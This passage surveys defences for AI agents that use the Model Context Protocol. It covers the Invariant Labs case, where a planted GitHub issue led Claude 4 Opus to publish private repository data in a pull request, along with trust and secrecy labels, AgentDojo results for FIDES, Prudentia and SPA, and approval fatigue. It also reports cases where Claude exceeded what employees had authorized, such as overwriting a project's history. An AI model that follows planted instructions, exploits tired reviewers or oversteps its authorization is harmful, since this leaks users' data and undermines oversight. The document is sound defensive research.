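Model Context Protocol also describes a disagreement about how useful the hints are. Developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. Businesses want more kinds of hint than the protocol offers.

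### The attack through GitHub's server

Hints describe one tool at a time, but an attack can combine several tools that are harmless on their own. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated such an attack on coding assistants, and Microsoft later used it as an example. The security company set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. It then posted an issue in the public repository with instructions to publish information about the game's author.

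The user asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, fetched material from the private repositories and put it in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. The pull request revealed the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and details of private projects. The company attacked its own demonstration account, so the test shows that the attack works but not that anyone had used it.

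Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching it. Accurate hints would have helped little, because listing issues and reading files are read-only, and opening a pull request adds content without deleting any. Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs observed that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

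Willison calls the dangerous combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Users often connect several servers at once, so a tool's developer can't know what other tools the agent will have.

Invariant Labs suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session. That rule needs no labels and would have stopped the attack, but it would also stop an agent from making the same fix in two repositories. GitHub added a "lockdown mode", which GitHub (2025) describes as showing agents only content from people with push access, who can change the public repository directly. This keeps out strangers' malicious issues, but also their genuine bug reports.

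### GitHub's labels

GitHub's server can now label its results instead, if the user turns the feature on. Microsoft, which worked with GitHub on the labels, describes everything from private repositories as trusted and everything from public ones as untrusted. But according to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), which documents the label software as of May 18, the code applies that rule to files but treats issues as untrusted even in private repositories. Later documentation on pkg.go.dev adds rules for other kinds of content.

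| Content | In a public repository | In a private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Untrusted, public | Trusted, private |
| Issues | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, private |
| Logs of automated jobs | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, private |
| Published releases | Trusted, public | Trusted, private |
| Security alerts | Untrusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| List of collaborators | Trusted, private | Trusted, private |

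The rule for files depends on who can change them. Anyone can propose a change to a public repository, but only collaborators can change a private one.

Suppose a developer copies a setup guide from a website into a file in a private repository, and the guide contains a sentence telling AI agents to delete the backup scripts. GitHub's server labels the file trusted because only collaborators can save files there, regardless of who wrote the text. If the agent's policy allows deletions in a trusted context, the attack succeeds. If the developer had pasted the same guide into an issue, the server would have labeled it untrusted and the policy would have stopped the deletion.

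The file's private label would not prevent the deletion, because nothing leaves the repository. It might not prevent a leak either. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams allows any message from a trusted context, and under a similar policy the agent could post private code if the planted sentence contained that instruction.

GitHub could label all files untrusted, but coding agents read files to change them, so almost every edit would need approval. It could instead label only certain folders untrusted, such as those for outside documentation and copied software libraries. The setup guide would then be labeled untrusted only if the developer had saved it in one of those folders.

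GitHub's products differ in what they treat as trusted. Its Agentic Workflows feature runs agents automatically in repositories and filters what they can read. According to GitHub Next, the feature gives its highest trust level to changes merged into a repository, even a public one, because a maintainer accepted them. It also treats everything in a private repository as approved, including issues. The server instead labels files in public repositories and issues in private ones as untrusted.

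Both approaches are defensible. A maintainer has probably read a merged change but may have missed an instruction aimed at an agent. A private issue usually comes from a colleague, but the colleague may have pasted in a customer's email. By default, GitHub applies the workflow filter only to public repositories, so that email would reach the agent.

Trust labels alone also can't stop every leak. When GitHub Next described Agentic Workflows, the system tracked secrecy but did not enforce it. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported that researchers had again used a public issue to extract private material, this time through Agentic Workflows.

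### Mixed results and missing labels

A search can return issues from several repositories at once. GitHub's server gives the whole result one label because the agent receives the items together and could copy them together. The first version of the rule labeled the whole result public if even one repository was public, according to the GitHub developers' description of the change. If a search had found a public bug report and a private note about an unannounced product, the result would have been labeled public, and a secrecy check would have let the agent post both.

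The later rule on pkg.go.dev makes the result private if any matching repository is private. This is the correct join, but it is more restrictive than the earlier rule. If a search returns 29 public issues and one private issue, the agent can't quote any of the 30 in public without an exception. The agent could avoid this by searching only public repositories.

The server can also fail to label a file, because it first has to look up whether the repository is public. In the change that gokhanarkan, a GitHub developer, proposed for file labels, the server returned the file unlabeled if that lookup failed. The client then has to apply its own default, and if that default is "public", a brief fault at GitHub could make private code publishable. Labeling the file private whenever the lookup failed would be safer, and would cause little disruption if failures were rare.

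### Carrying labels in the protocol

MCP has no standard field for these labels, so GitHub and Microsoft put them in `_meta`, a field where clients and servers can include any extra information. Older clients keep working because they ignore entries they don't recognize, but this also means a private label has no effect unless the client supports it.

Microsoft published a prototype that can label individual parts of a tool call or result. A part without a label inherits the label of the larger part that contains it, and a container without a label gets one from its contents. In Microsoft's example, an agent asks to post a message to a Teams channel. The call as a whole is untrusted and public, while the message text has its own label, trusted and readable by two people. The channel's address has no label, so it inherits the call's label and is untrusted.

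This saves a lot of labeling, because a server can label a whole email and then mark only the parts that differ. It works less well if the only labeled part is unusual. If a server labels an email's date trusted but leaves the body unlabeled, the email as a whole could take the date's label. If that label then passed down to the body, a stranger's text would count as trusted. Microsoft's description doesn't specify whether a borrowed label can be passed down. A careful implementation would give the body a strict default instead.

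### Gateways for servers without labels

Most servers supply no labels, so Microsoft also released a gateway, a program that sits between the client and its servers and adds labels to the results. For each tool, someone has to describe the format of the results, write a function that determines their labels, and write or choose a policy. This work is reasonable for a company's mail server but too much to do for every server an employee might try.

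Microsoft suggests a less demanding method that uses the hints. The gateway copies the request's labels to the result in case anything in the request reappears there. It also labels results as untrusted if they come from open-world tools and as private if they come from tools that require a login.

The protocol's defaults make this work even for a tool with no hints. Data from an undescribed payroll tool that requires a login would be labeled untrusted and private, whereas the FIDES default would label it public.

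Microsoft also suggests policies based on the hints. A read-only, closed-world tool can always run. A read-only, open-world tool can run only if everything in the request is public, because a web search for "Leeds office closure" reveals the plan to the search company. Destructive tools may always need a person's review. But an undescribed weather tool counts as destructive by default, so a gateway that applied this rule strictly would interrupt the user for every forecast. Here, assuming the worst about the tool would be a greater nuisance than assuming the worst about its results.

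The login rule works poorly for GitHub's server because the server uses a personal access key even to read public repositories. GitHub avoids this problem in its own labels by checking each repository.

Closed-world tools are a less obvious problem. The specification's example is a memory tool, which stores an agent's notes. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page on Monday and saves a summary. On Tuesday, in a new run, the agent requests notes on the subject from the memory tool. The request contains nothing untrusted and the tool is closed-world, so the rule gives no reason to label the result untrusted, even though the summary may repeat the attacker's instructions. To catch this, the gateway would have to store Monday's untrusted label with the summary.

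### SAMOS: one label for each tool

Ntousakis proposes a simpler gateway called SAMOS, which labels tools rather than data. The server's developer or an administrator gives each tool two labels, each high or low, for the secrecy of what it reads and the secrecy of the places it writes to. Both labels are compulsory, so SAMOS needs no default as long as somebody supplies them. Optional labels list what the tool may use, such as particular folders or websites.

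A session normally starts at low and changes level according to the tools the agent uses. In the GitHub attack, the agent reads public issues, which makes the session low. When the agent follows the planted instructions and tries to read a private repository, SAMOS blocks the request. FIDES would let the agent read the repository but stop it from publishing the contents. Blocking earlier keeps the private contents out of the agent's context, but it also prevents an agent that has read a public bug report from examining the private code that caused the bug.

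A single label doesn't suit GitHub's own `get_file_contents`, which reads both public and private files. If an administrator labels the tool high, SAMOS blocks even public files in a low session, but if the label is low, SAMOS lets private files through. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report the secrecy of each file, as GitHub's labels now do, or splitting it into separate tools for public and private files.

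The thesis tests SAMOS on the GitHub attack but reports no measurements of how many ordinary tasks it would interrupt. It assumes that the tools themselves are trustworthy, and it identifies manual labeling as its main limitation. The July 2026 version of MCP may create another difficulty. SAMOS tracks secrecy across a session, but that version made the protocol stateless, so each request stands alone. A gateway now needs its own way to tell which requests belong to the same run.

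### Sources with mixed content

Labeling by source leaves far fewer unknown items. But like the single-level channels on military computers, it works well only if everything a source returns has similar authors and readers.

An inbox doesn't meet that condition. Suppose 200 messages arrive in a week, 30 of them from outside the company. If the whole inbox is labeled untrusted, the label is too strict for most of the 170 internal messages, and the agent can't act on a manager's request without approval. If the inbox is labeled trusted, any of the 30 outside messages can steer the agent. Labeling the whole inbox private also doesn't show that Priya may read one message and Marco another.

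A component built to parse email, like the one GitHub Next uses for GitHub's data, can label each message more accurately by using its sender and recipients. Developers would have to write and maintain such a component for every important source. For other sources, a label for the whole source is still more informative than one default for everything, especially if it errs toward marking content as untrusted.

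### Proposals for the standard

According to Model Context Protocol, five proposals for new hints or related features were open in March 2026. They included a hint for secrets, one for unsafe output, and a broader set of trust and sensitivity labels, written by people at GitHub and OpenAI. A group formed to study the proposals, but under Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 20, it can recommend changes but not make binding ones. The trust and sensitivity proposal was still a draft then.

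Experimental code for that proposal also existed by April. The proposal would let servers declare that data contained health, financial or login details (kapil8811, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*). The specification released in July still has only the original four hints. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a separate proposal for information-flow labels and policies.

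Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, would go further and require labels for what a tool can do, how secret its data is and how far to trust its output. A server could also answer "unsure", for example about whether a calendar entry contains personal information, and the client would then ask the user. This distinguishes data the server cannot classify from data its author forgot to label. In a formal model, the design ruled out the leaks they had specified while still allowing safe tasks, but they had not yet built it into a working agent.

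Requiring labels would leave fewer of them blank but wouldn't make them accurate. Model Context Protocol argues that if a proposal is useful only when its labels are accurate, it belongs in a layer that can enforce them, not among the hints. This is a serious objection to letting an unknown server declare its own output trusted or public.

The objection is weaker for labels that add restrictions. If an unknown server marks a result secret, a client can accept the label without proof, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary block. A client could therefore accept stricter labels from any server and looser ones only from servers it trusts. A malicious server could still obstruct an agent by marking everything secret, but the user could disconnect the server.

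## What restrictive labels cost agents in tests

Frequent unnecessary blocks reduce the number of tasks an agent finishes. Researchers have measured this loss mainly with AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. AgentDojo also plants malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads, so researchers can count both finished tasks and successful attacks.

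### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo supplies no labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own to test FIDES. For secrecy, they assumed that an email's sender and recipients may read it. For trust, they marked any field that AgentDojo's attacks use as untrusted. Some attacks arrive in the body of an email, so they marked every email body untrusted, including harmless ones. This is close to a strict trust default for outside text, although a real company wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

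In tests with GPT-4o, no attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent or FIDES when label checks were on. With the checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, which still hid untrusted text.

These counts leave out some cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks. In one, planted text made the agent tell its user that a certain place was gorgeous and worth a visit. The checks don't prevent this because they apply to tool calls, not to what the agent tells its user. Costa and colleagues suggest showing the user the untrusted label or blocking the text.

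They also ran the tasks without attacks to measure how many the agents could still complete. The table shows the share completed with o1, the stronger of their two models. "Labels only" is an ordinary agent that reads everything and has its tool calls checked. The second column gives the share of tasks in which the agent must read something before it can decide what to do next.

| Setting | Next step depends on what the agent reads | No checks | Labels only | FIDES with checks |
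|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 44% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 43% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four settings, agents completed 84% of tasks without checks, 44% with labels only, and 61% with FIDES. With its checks turned off, FIDES completed 78%, so about 6 points of its loss came from working with hidden text and about 17 from the checks.

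Performance fell sharply in banking because many of the tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The label check can't distinguish instructions the user wants followed from ones an attacker planted, so it blocks both. Performance fell less in travel because many of the tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no information reaches the wrong reader. A strict trust label therefore greatly limits agents that carry out written requests but has little effect on those that forward and summarize email.

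Switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised average task completion from 50% to 61% for FIDES, which lets the agent hide text, but only from 42% to 44% for an agent with labels only. The labels-only agent gained little because reading an untrusted email blocks the same tools however well the agent reasons.

A task can also count as completed when the agent did it poorly. One banking task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions but left the amounts visible. GPT-4o flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description, and the task counted as completed. The check allowed the change because the agent hadn't read anything untrusted.

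### What the comparison leaves out

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that separates planning from reading more strictly than FIDES does. In CaMeL, one model writes the plan as program code, and the plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES can open hidden text when needed.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defenses such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it in effect gives the undefended agent unlimited human help and the defended agent none. The undefended agent may take any action, whereas a careful company would have a person approve every risky one. The defended agent can't get approval for a blocked call, so the call counts as a failure.

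They propose two measures that count the help. Let *v* be the number of tool calls in a task that need a person's approval. Then

approval load = the sum of *v* over all completed tasks

completion at *k* = the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, which need zero, one and four approvals, and fails the fourth. Its approval load is 5, and its completion is 25% at *k* = 0, 50% at *k* = 1 and 75% with no limit.

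Kolluri and colleagues ran AgentDojo five times with each agent. An ordinary agent based on o3-mini, which needed approval for every consequential call, completed 62.5% of tasks with 48.2 approvals on average. It completed 24.3% of tasks without any approvals. Adding basic labels to this agent left its total completion unchanged, but cut the approvals to 32.4 and raised the share of tasks completed without any to 35.5%. FIDES needed 18.8 approvals and completed 50.1% of tasks without any.

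So a strict trust label can add work or save it, depending on what a company would do otherwise. GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, asks its user to approve every call that does more than read. Even a label that treats all outside text as untrusted reduces the number of approval requests in such a product. The same label adds interruptions for a company that lets its agents act unsupervised, but that company is otherwise exposed to the attacks that the label would stop.

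The measures assume that a person approves every harmless call and refuses every attack, which tired reviewers don't always do. They also treat a passed label check as a full substitute for approval. Kolluri and colleagues point out that this is true only for security, since a person might also catch an ordinary mistake by the model. The approval load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can lower its load by failing more often.

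### Telling the agent about the labels

An agent that isn't shown the rules may open a hidden email unnecessarily and then be unable to send a payment. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that shows the model the labels and each tool's policy. Before opening hidden text, the model has to explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it plans to make next. If none of those calls needs a trusted context, it can open the text without asking anyone.

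Prudentia can reduce the number of approvals an agent needs by asking the user to endorse untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an untrusted email containing a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a restricted tool. An agent that opened the email would need ten approvals. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten items after a single question.

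One advantage of the ten approvals was that the user saw each action before it happened. If nine items in an email are routine and the tenth changes a supplier's bank account, a user who skims the email and endorses it has also approved that change. A single endorsement saves the most effort when the text is short enough to read properly or comes from someone the user trusts.

| Model | Approvals, FIDES | Approvals, Prudentia | Completed without approvals, FIDES | Completed without approvals, Prudentia |
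|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

The study's headline results are that Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES (with o4-mini) and completed up to 9% more tasks without approvals (with o3-mini). An appendix reports larger gains with GPT-5, at 5.7 times fewer approvals and almost 16 points more tasks. Prudentia with GPT-5 completed 72.7% of tasks without approvals, about as many as the ordinary agent completed with unlimited approvals (72.3%). With GPT-4o, the only one of the four models that lacks step-by-step reasoning, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both measures, so knowing the rules seems to help only models that can take them into account when planning.

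Planning also uses more computing. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, the average cost per task was about 0.4 cents with basic labels, 1.5 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia. The study didn't try to reduce these costs. Ten seconds of a person's time to approve an action probably costs more.

Prudentia can ask for endorsement but not for declassification, which Kolluri and colleagues left out because sharing private information depends so much on the situation that a person should judge each message separately. One question can therefore undo an overly strict trust label for a whole task, while an overly strict secrecy label leads to a question at every step.

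They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. It contains 84 cases on simulated copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and the discussion site Reddit. The user asks the agent to comment on or upvote a post, and the page contains text meant to divert the agent from that task. Prudentia treated everything visitors had written as untrusted and the site's own buttons and text boxes as trusted.

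Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also needed no approvals, while the ordinary agent needed between one and nearly four per task. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. With o4-mini on Reddit, it completed 64% of tasks and the ordinary agent completed 36%, because the planted instructions often confused the ordinary agent.

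This is the best result for strict labels in any of these tests, in large part because of the tasks. An agent can upvote a post without reading it, so the untrusted text could stay hidden throughout. If the user had asked it to upvote only posts that make a good argument, it would have had to read them.

### Plans checked before they run

Prudentia softens the effect of strict labels by letting the agent plan around them and ask for help. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a design that allows neither. SPA's model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A program then works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the whole plan if any step breaks a rule. The model can't try again, and no person can make an exception.

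With the small model gpt-5.4-nano, the label checks reduced task completion on AgentDojo from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version that splits each task into several requests over one conversation, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The checks stopped about half of all runs, typically because a plan passed one tool's untrusted result to another tool that required trusted input.

The checks prevented very few attacks. Without them, 4 of 949 attacks on the single-request tasks succeeded, all in banking. With them, none did. Most attacks had failed before the labels mattered, because the model committed to its plan before it could read any planted instruction. For this agent and these attacks, the checks lowered task completion by 24 points and reduced the attack success rate from 0.4% to zero.

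That trade may look worse than it is, because the attacks were a weak test of what the labels are for. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker has changed the account number on the invoice, the agent can follow a sensible plan and still send the money to the attacker, who doesn't need to inject any instructions. A label on the account number would stop the payment. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks hardly test this kind of delayed harm.

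They suggest giving each part of a tool call its own requirement. An agent could then take a payment's description from the invoice, but not the account number. The Java tracker WASP similarly let visitors supply values but not commands.

### Adding more secret tools

The AgentDojo results are mostly about trust. Gregory and colleagues' simulation, which uses no language model, has a single "sensitive" label that works like a secrecy label. The loss is the share of calls that introduce this label or run under it.

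The avoidable loss is a given network's loss minus the loss in the ideal network, where agents directly exchange only what the task requires. If 8 of a task's 20 calls are sensitive in the real network and 6 are in the ideal one, the loss is 40%, of which 10 percentage points are avoidable.

In the main experiment, five agents carried out 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, and between 4 and 20 of the calls in a task introduced the label. With four such calls, the avoidable loss was about 5 points in a star network (where every message goes through one coordinator), 4 in a hierarchy and 3 in a ring. It was lowest in a network where every agent could reach every other directly. Networks with a larger share of the possible links had smaller losses, with a correlation of −0.96.

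Giving the sensitive tools to the same few agents reduced the total loss but increased the avoidable part in the less connected layouts, because the grouping reduced the loss even more in the ideal network. If one agent handles all the banking but sends its results through a shared coordinator, the coordinator still picks up the label.

Gregory and colleagues' experiment can be read as a rough model of a default label, though they don't discuss defaults. Treating every undescribed tool as secret increases the number of calls that introduce the label. Suppose 4 of 20 calls use tools that really are secret and another 6 use undescribed tools. If the default is public, 4 calls introduce the label and the loss is at least 20%. If the default is secret, 10 calls do and the loss is at least 50%, before the label has spread to any other call.

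If nobody has described the tools, the strict default makes all 20 calls sensitive. The loss is then 100% in every network, including the ideal one, so rearranging the agents cannot reduce it. A company with few labels would gain more from describing its most-used tools than from reorganizing its agents.

The loss overstates the practical harm, because a call that runs under a sensitive label may still be allowed. An agent that has read the payroll can still work out a budget and report it to the payroll manager. The harm begins when the agent has to send something to a person or tool that isn't allowed to receive it, and the simulation doesn't check whether recipients are allowed.

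### Dropping labels that had no effect

Much of the loss comes from the cautious assumption that a model's output depends on everything it has read. If an agent reads ten emails but its answer depends on only two, the answer doesn't need the labels of the other eight.

In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), Siddiqui and colleagues proposed having the model rewrite its answer using only the messages that influenced it. According to Costa and colleagues, the rewritten answer is about as useful as the original and can carry a less restrictive label. Dropping the other messages' labels is fairly safe because the model doesn't see those messages when it writes the final answer, and they can affect it only by influencing which messages were kept.

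*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) skips the rewriting. It estimates which inputs the output used from the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each part of the earlier text as it writes. Xu and colleagues prove that a model can attend closely to text without using it, and that text with very little attention can still decide the answer. *Sightline* therefore can't drop every input that got little attention, and instead learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate use.

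Sightline's users choose what share of real influences it may miss, and it sets its threshold from examples with known answers. On programs from 2,103 families of open-source projects, with the limit set at 1%, Sightline identified between 44% and 66% of the inputs that had no effect on the output, depending on the model. But only 12% to 14% of all inputs had no effect, and the labels on the rest have to stay.

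To test agents, Xu and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs in which a small open model, Qwen3-8B, was under attack. They examined 120 steps from 106 runs. With the limit set at 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real influences, averaged over runs. The best of seven other methods removed 38.3%, and the rest removed at most 15.7%.

One remaining label is enough to block a call, so removing half of the unnecessary labels frees fewer than half of the blocked calls. Suppose an agent has read two unlabeled newsletters that it didn't use, and the default marks both as untrusted. If Sightline independently has a 50% chance of dropping each label, it drops both 25% of the time. With four unused newsletters, it drops all four labels about 6% of the time.

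A miss is more serious than an unnecessary label. If the agent's reply repeats a salary but Sightline fails to detect the payroll's effect on it, the reply loses its secrecy label and can go to anyone. If a planted instruction caused a payment and Sightline misses the connection, the payment appears to come from the user's request alone. Suppose 1,000 messages contain a secret that their recipients aren't allowed to see. At a miss rate of 3.9%, 39 of them would go out. If a leak does 1,000 units of harm and a needless block does 5, as in the earlier examples, Sightline would have to prevent 7,800 needless blocks to make up for those leaks.

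A FIDES-style policy still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack after Sightline had removed labels, which is a better result than the miss rate suggests. But the miss rate holds only if new inputs resemble the examples used to set the threshold, and attackers can choose inputs that don't. AgentDojo's attacks are older than Sightline, so none was designed to influence a model while leaving an unusual pattern of attention. Until someone tests such attacks, using Sightline to avoid interruptions before minor actions would be safer than letting it clear payments.

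Sightline adds only about 2% to the time the model takes to write. It requires the model's attention data, which companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal. For closed models, an open model can reread the recorded text instead. This was about as accurate as direct access in tests where four open models each read the others' output as if it came from closed models.

### Flows that labels miss

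Labels can also miss influences. Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, a program that examines an agent's records after a run and looks for outside text that affected a sensitive action. It cannot block anything, but it can show where the labels failed. They illustrate the problem with three cases:

- A web page contains a hidden request to include a confidential patient note in a memo, reworded. The agent does so, and no phrase of the original survives.
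- A search result states that all findings must go to a certain web address before the agent runs any code. The agent sends them there.
- An agent saves a confidential sales forecast in its memory. Days later, in a new session, it puts the figures in a report.

NeuroTaint compares meanings to catch the first case. For the second, it replaces the search result with neutral text and checks whether the agent would still have sent the findings. For the third, it saves a record of the source with the note.

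Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 such scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint scored 0.93 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses, while their version of FIDES scored 0.52. They designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is built to detect, so it may overstate the gap.

The second case also seems unfair to FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it. Once the model has read the search result, FIDES treats the whole context as untrusted. If the tool that sends data out requires a trusted context, FIDES blocks any call to it. Cai and colleagues describe a weaker version that follows known paths from one tool to another. In the first case, they agree that FIDES flags the path from web page to memo, but they object that it would also flag an honest research memo.

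The third case is a real weakness, and a strict default would help with it. The forecast lost its label when the first session ended, so the note is unlabeled when the agent retrieves it. If the default is untrusted but public, the agent could send the figures to anyone it is allowed to write to, whereas a default of "this user only" would keep the report with the user until somebody checked it. SPA has a better remedy, because it saves each result with its label and restores the label when a later request uses the result. The default then matters only for notes that some other program saved.

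### The tests supply the labels

In every experiment that measured how many tasks agents completed, the researchers labeled the data themselves. Costa and colleagues labeled every AgentDojo field, and Kolluri and colleagues adopted the same policies. Girrens and Wang assumed that whoever installs SPA has described each tool correctly, and they leave the effect of wrong descriptions to future work. Gregory and colleagues assigned the sensitive label at random. None of the four studies removed some of the labels to compare defaults for unlabeled data.

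Costa and colleagues mention defaults only briefly. They suggest that a system might give a document a default label and later change it from untrusted to trusted if a detector finds no prompt injections. They add that relying on the detector weakens the guarantee.

Sightline's test comes closer. Xu and colleagues ran their policy once with every tool result marked untrusted, as under a strict default, and once with only the results that contained an attack marked. Sightline let no attack through either way, but they do not report how many harmless calls it blocked, so the test does not show whether the strict version blocked more of them.

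The AgentDojo figures are still a reasonable guide to how a strict default for trust would affect agents. Costa and colleagues marked whole types of content untrusted, whoever had written it, and a strict default would do roughly the same to unlabeled text from outside. The figures are a poor guide to the effects of a strict default for secrecy. The reader lists were complete, and FIDES hid text in these tests only because it was untrusted, so the tests don't show how often a "this user only" label would stop an agent from answering a colleague.

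The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could delete the reader lists from 1%, 5% and 20% of AgentDojo's emails and files, then run the same tasks with defaults of public, "inside the company" and "this user only". They would need to count leaks as well as completed tasks and approvals, because a public default would probably look best on tasks and approvals. They should also delete lists in groups, such as a whole mailbox or folder, because missing labels tend to cluster.

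## Having a person or a model supply the missing label

A company can't label everything its agents read, the way researchers can label every email in a benchmark, but it doesn't have to give every unlabeled item the same label. It can ask the user about each item, have a model infer the label from the content and the situation, or rely on the agent's own model to treat text of unknown authority as untrusted. Each option replaces a fixed rule with a judgment, and researchers have started to measure how good those judgments are.

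### How carefully people approve

Most of the evidence on asking comes from coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked its user before changing a file or running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned that this can lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of the requests (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and, by August 2026, 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

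These approval rates alone are weak evidence of careless review. If 30 of every 1,000 requests deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the bad ones. Users may also supervise in ways the rate doesn't count, such as interrupting the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that letting the agent act without asking is about twice as common among experienced users as among new ones, but that experienced users also interrupt it more often.

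Users may approve some individual requests out of habit. In the same data, they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its individual requests, though this may be because a plan contains more to disagree with.

Measuring scrutiny requires slipping in requests that deserve a refusal. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative. Even so, this is much better evidence of weak scrutiny than the approval rate.

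People did better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these and refused about 6% of the actions the tasks required. The descriptions were in plain language and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had more reason to stay alert than someone watching hundreds of routine commands. Some approvals of out-of-bounds actions were also reasonable, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants did.

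Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents gave such approvals more often than others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with work rather than growing trust.

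Approval requests can also leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command without explaining its effect, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

These figures are about actions, and questions about labels may be easier. Alex can probably say whether Marco may see the sales figures more readily than whether a shell command is safe. But the number of questions matters in both cases. At the earlier rate of two unlabeled items per task, the user would have answered 50 questions after 25 tasks. Past 50, Anthropic's testers caught one dangerous command in twenty.

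### Asking less often

A sandbox reduces the number of questions by settling some in advance. The Claude Code sandbox lets the agent write freely inside the project folder and denies it network access by default, so only steps outside those limits need a decision. Anthropic reports that this cut permission requests by 84%. The reduction would probably be smaller for an agent that handles email, because most of its job is sending messages out.

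Standing rules, another possible solution, worked badly in Yan's study. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. This group blocked only about 40% of the out-of-bounds actions. When the agent asked about an out-of-bounds action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Yan's data don't establish why, and some of the group joined after random assignment had ended.

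Anthropic has a model answer most of the questions. In "auto mode", which became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, a second model reviews any action that could do real damage. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, the system goes back to asking the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that Anthropic had planted among its testers' requests.

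The reviewing model did less well on real work, missing 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorized. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly, for instance by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

Errors in both directions are available for some of these judges:

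| Who decides | Bad items allowed | Good items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | 86% | Not reported |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Code's reviewing model, on employees' real work | 17% | 0.4% |
| A model that sorts tools by their descriptions, in Yan's study | 14% | 4% |

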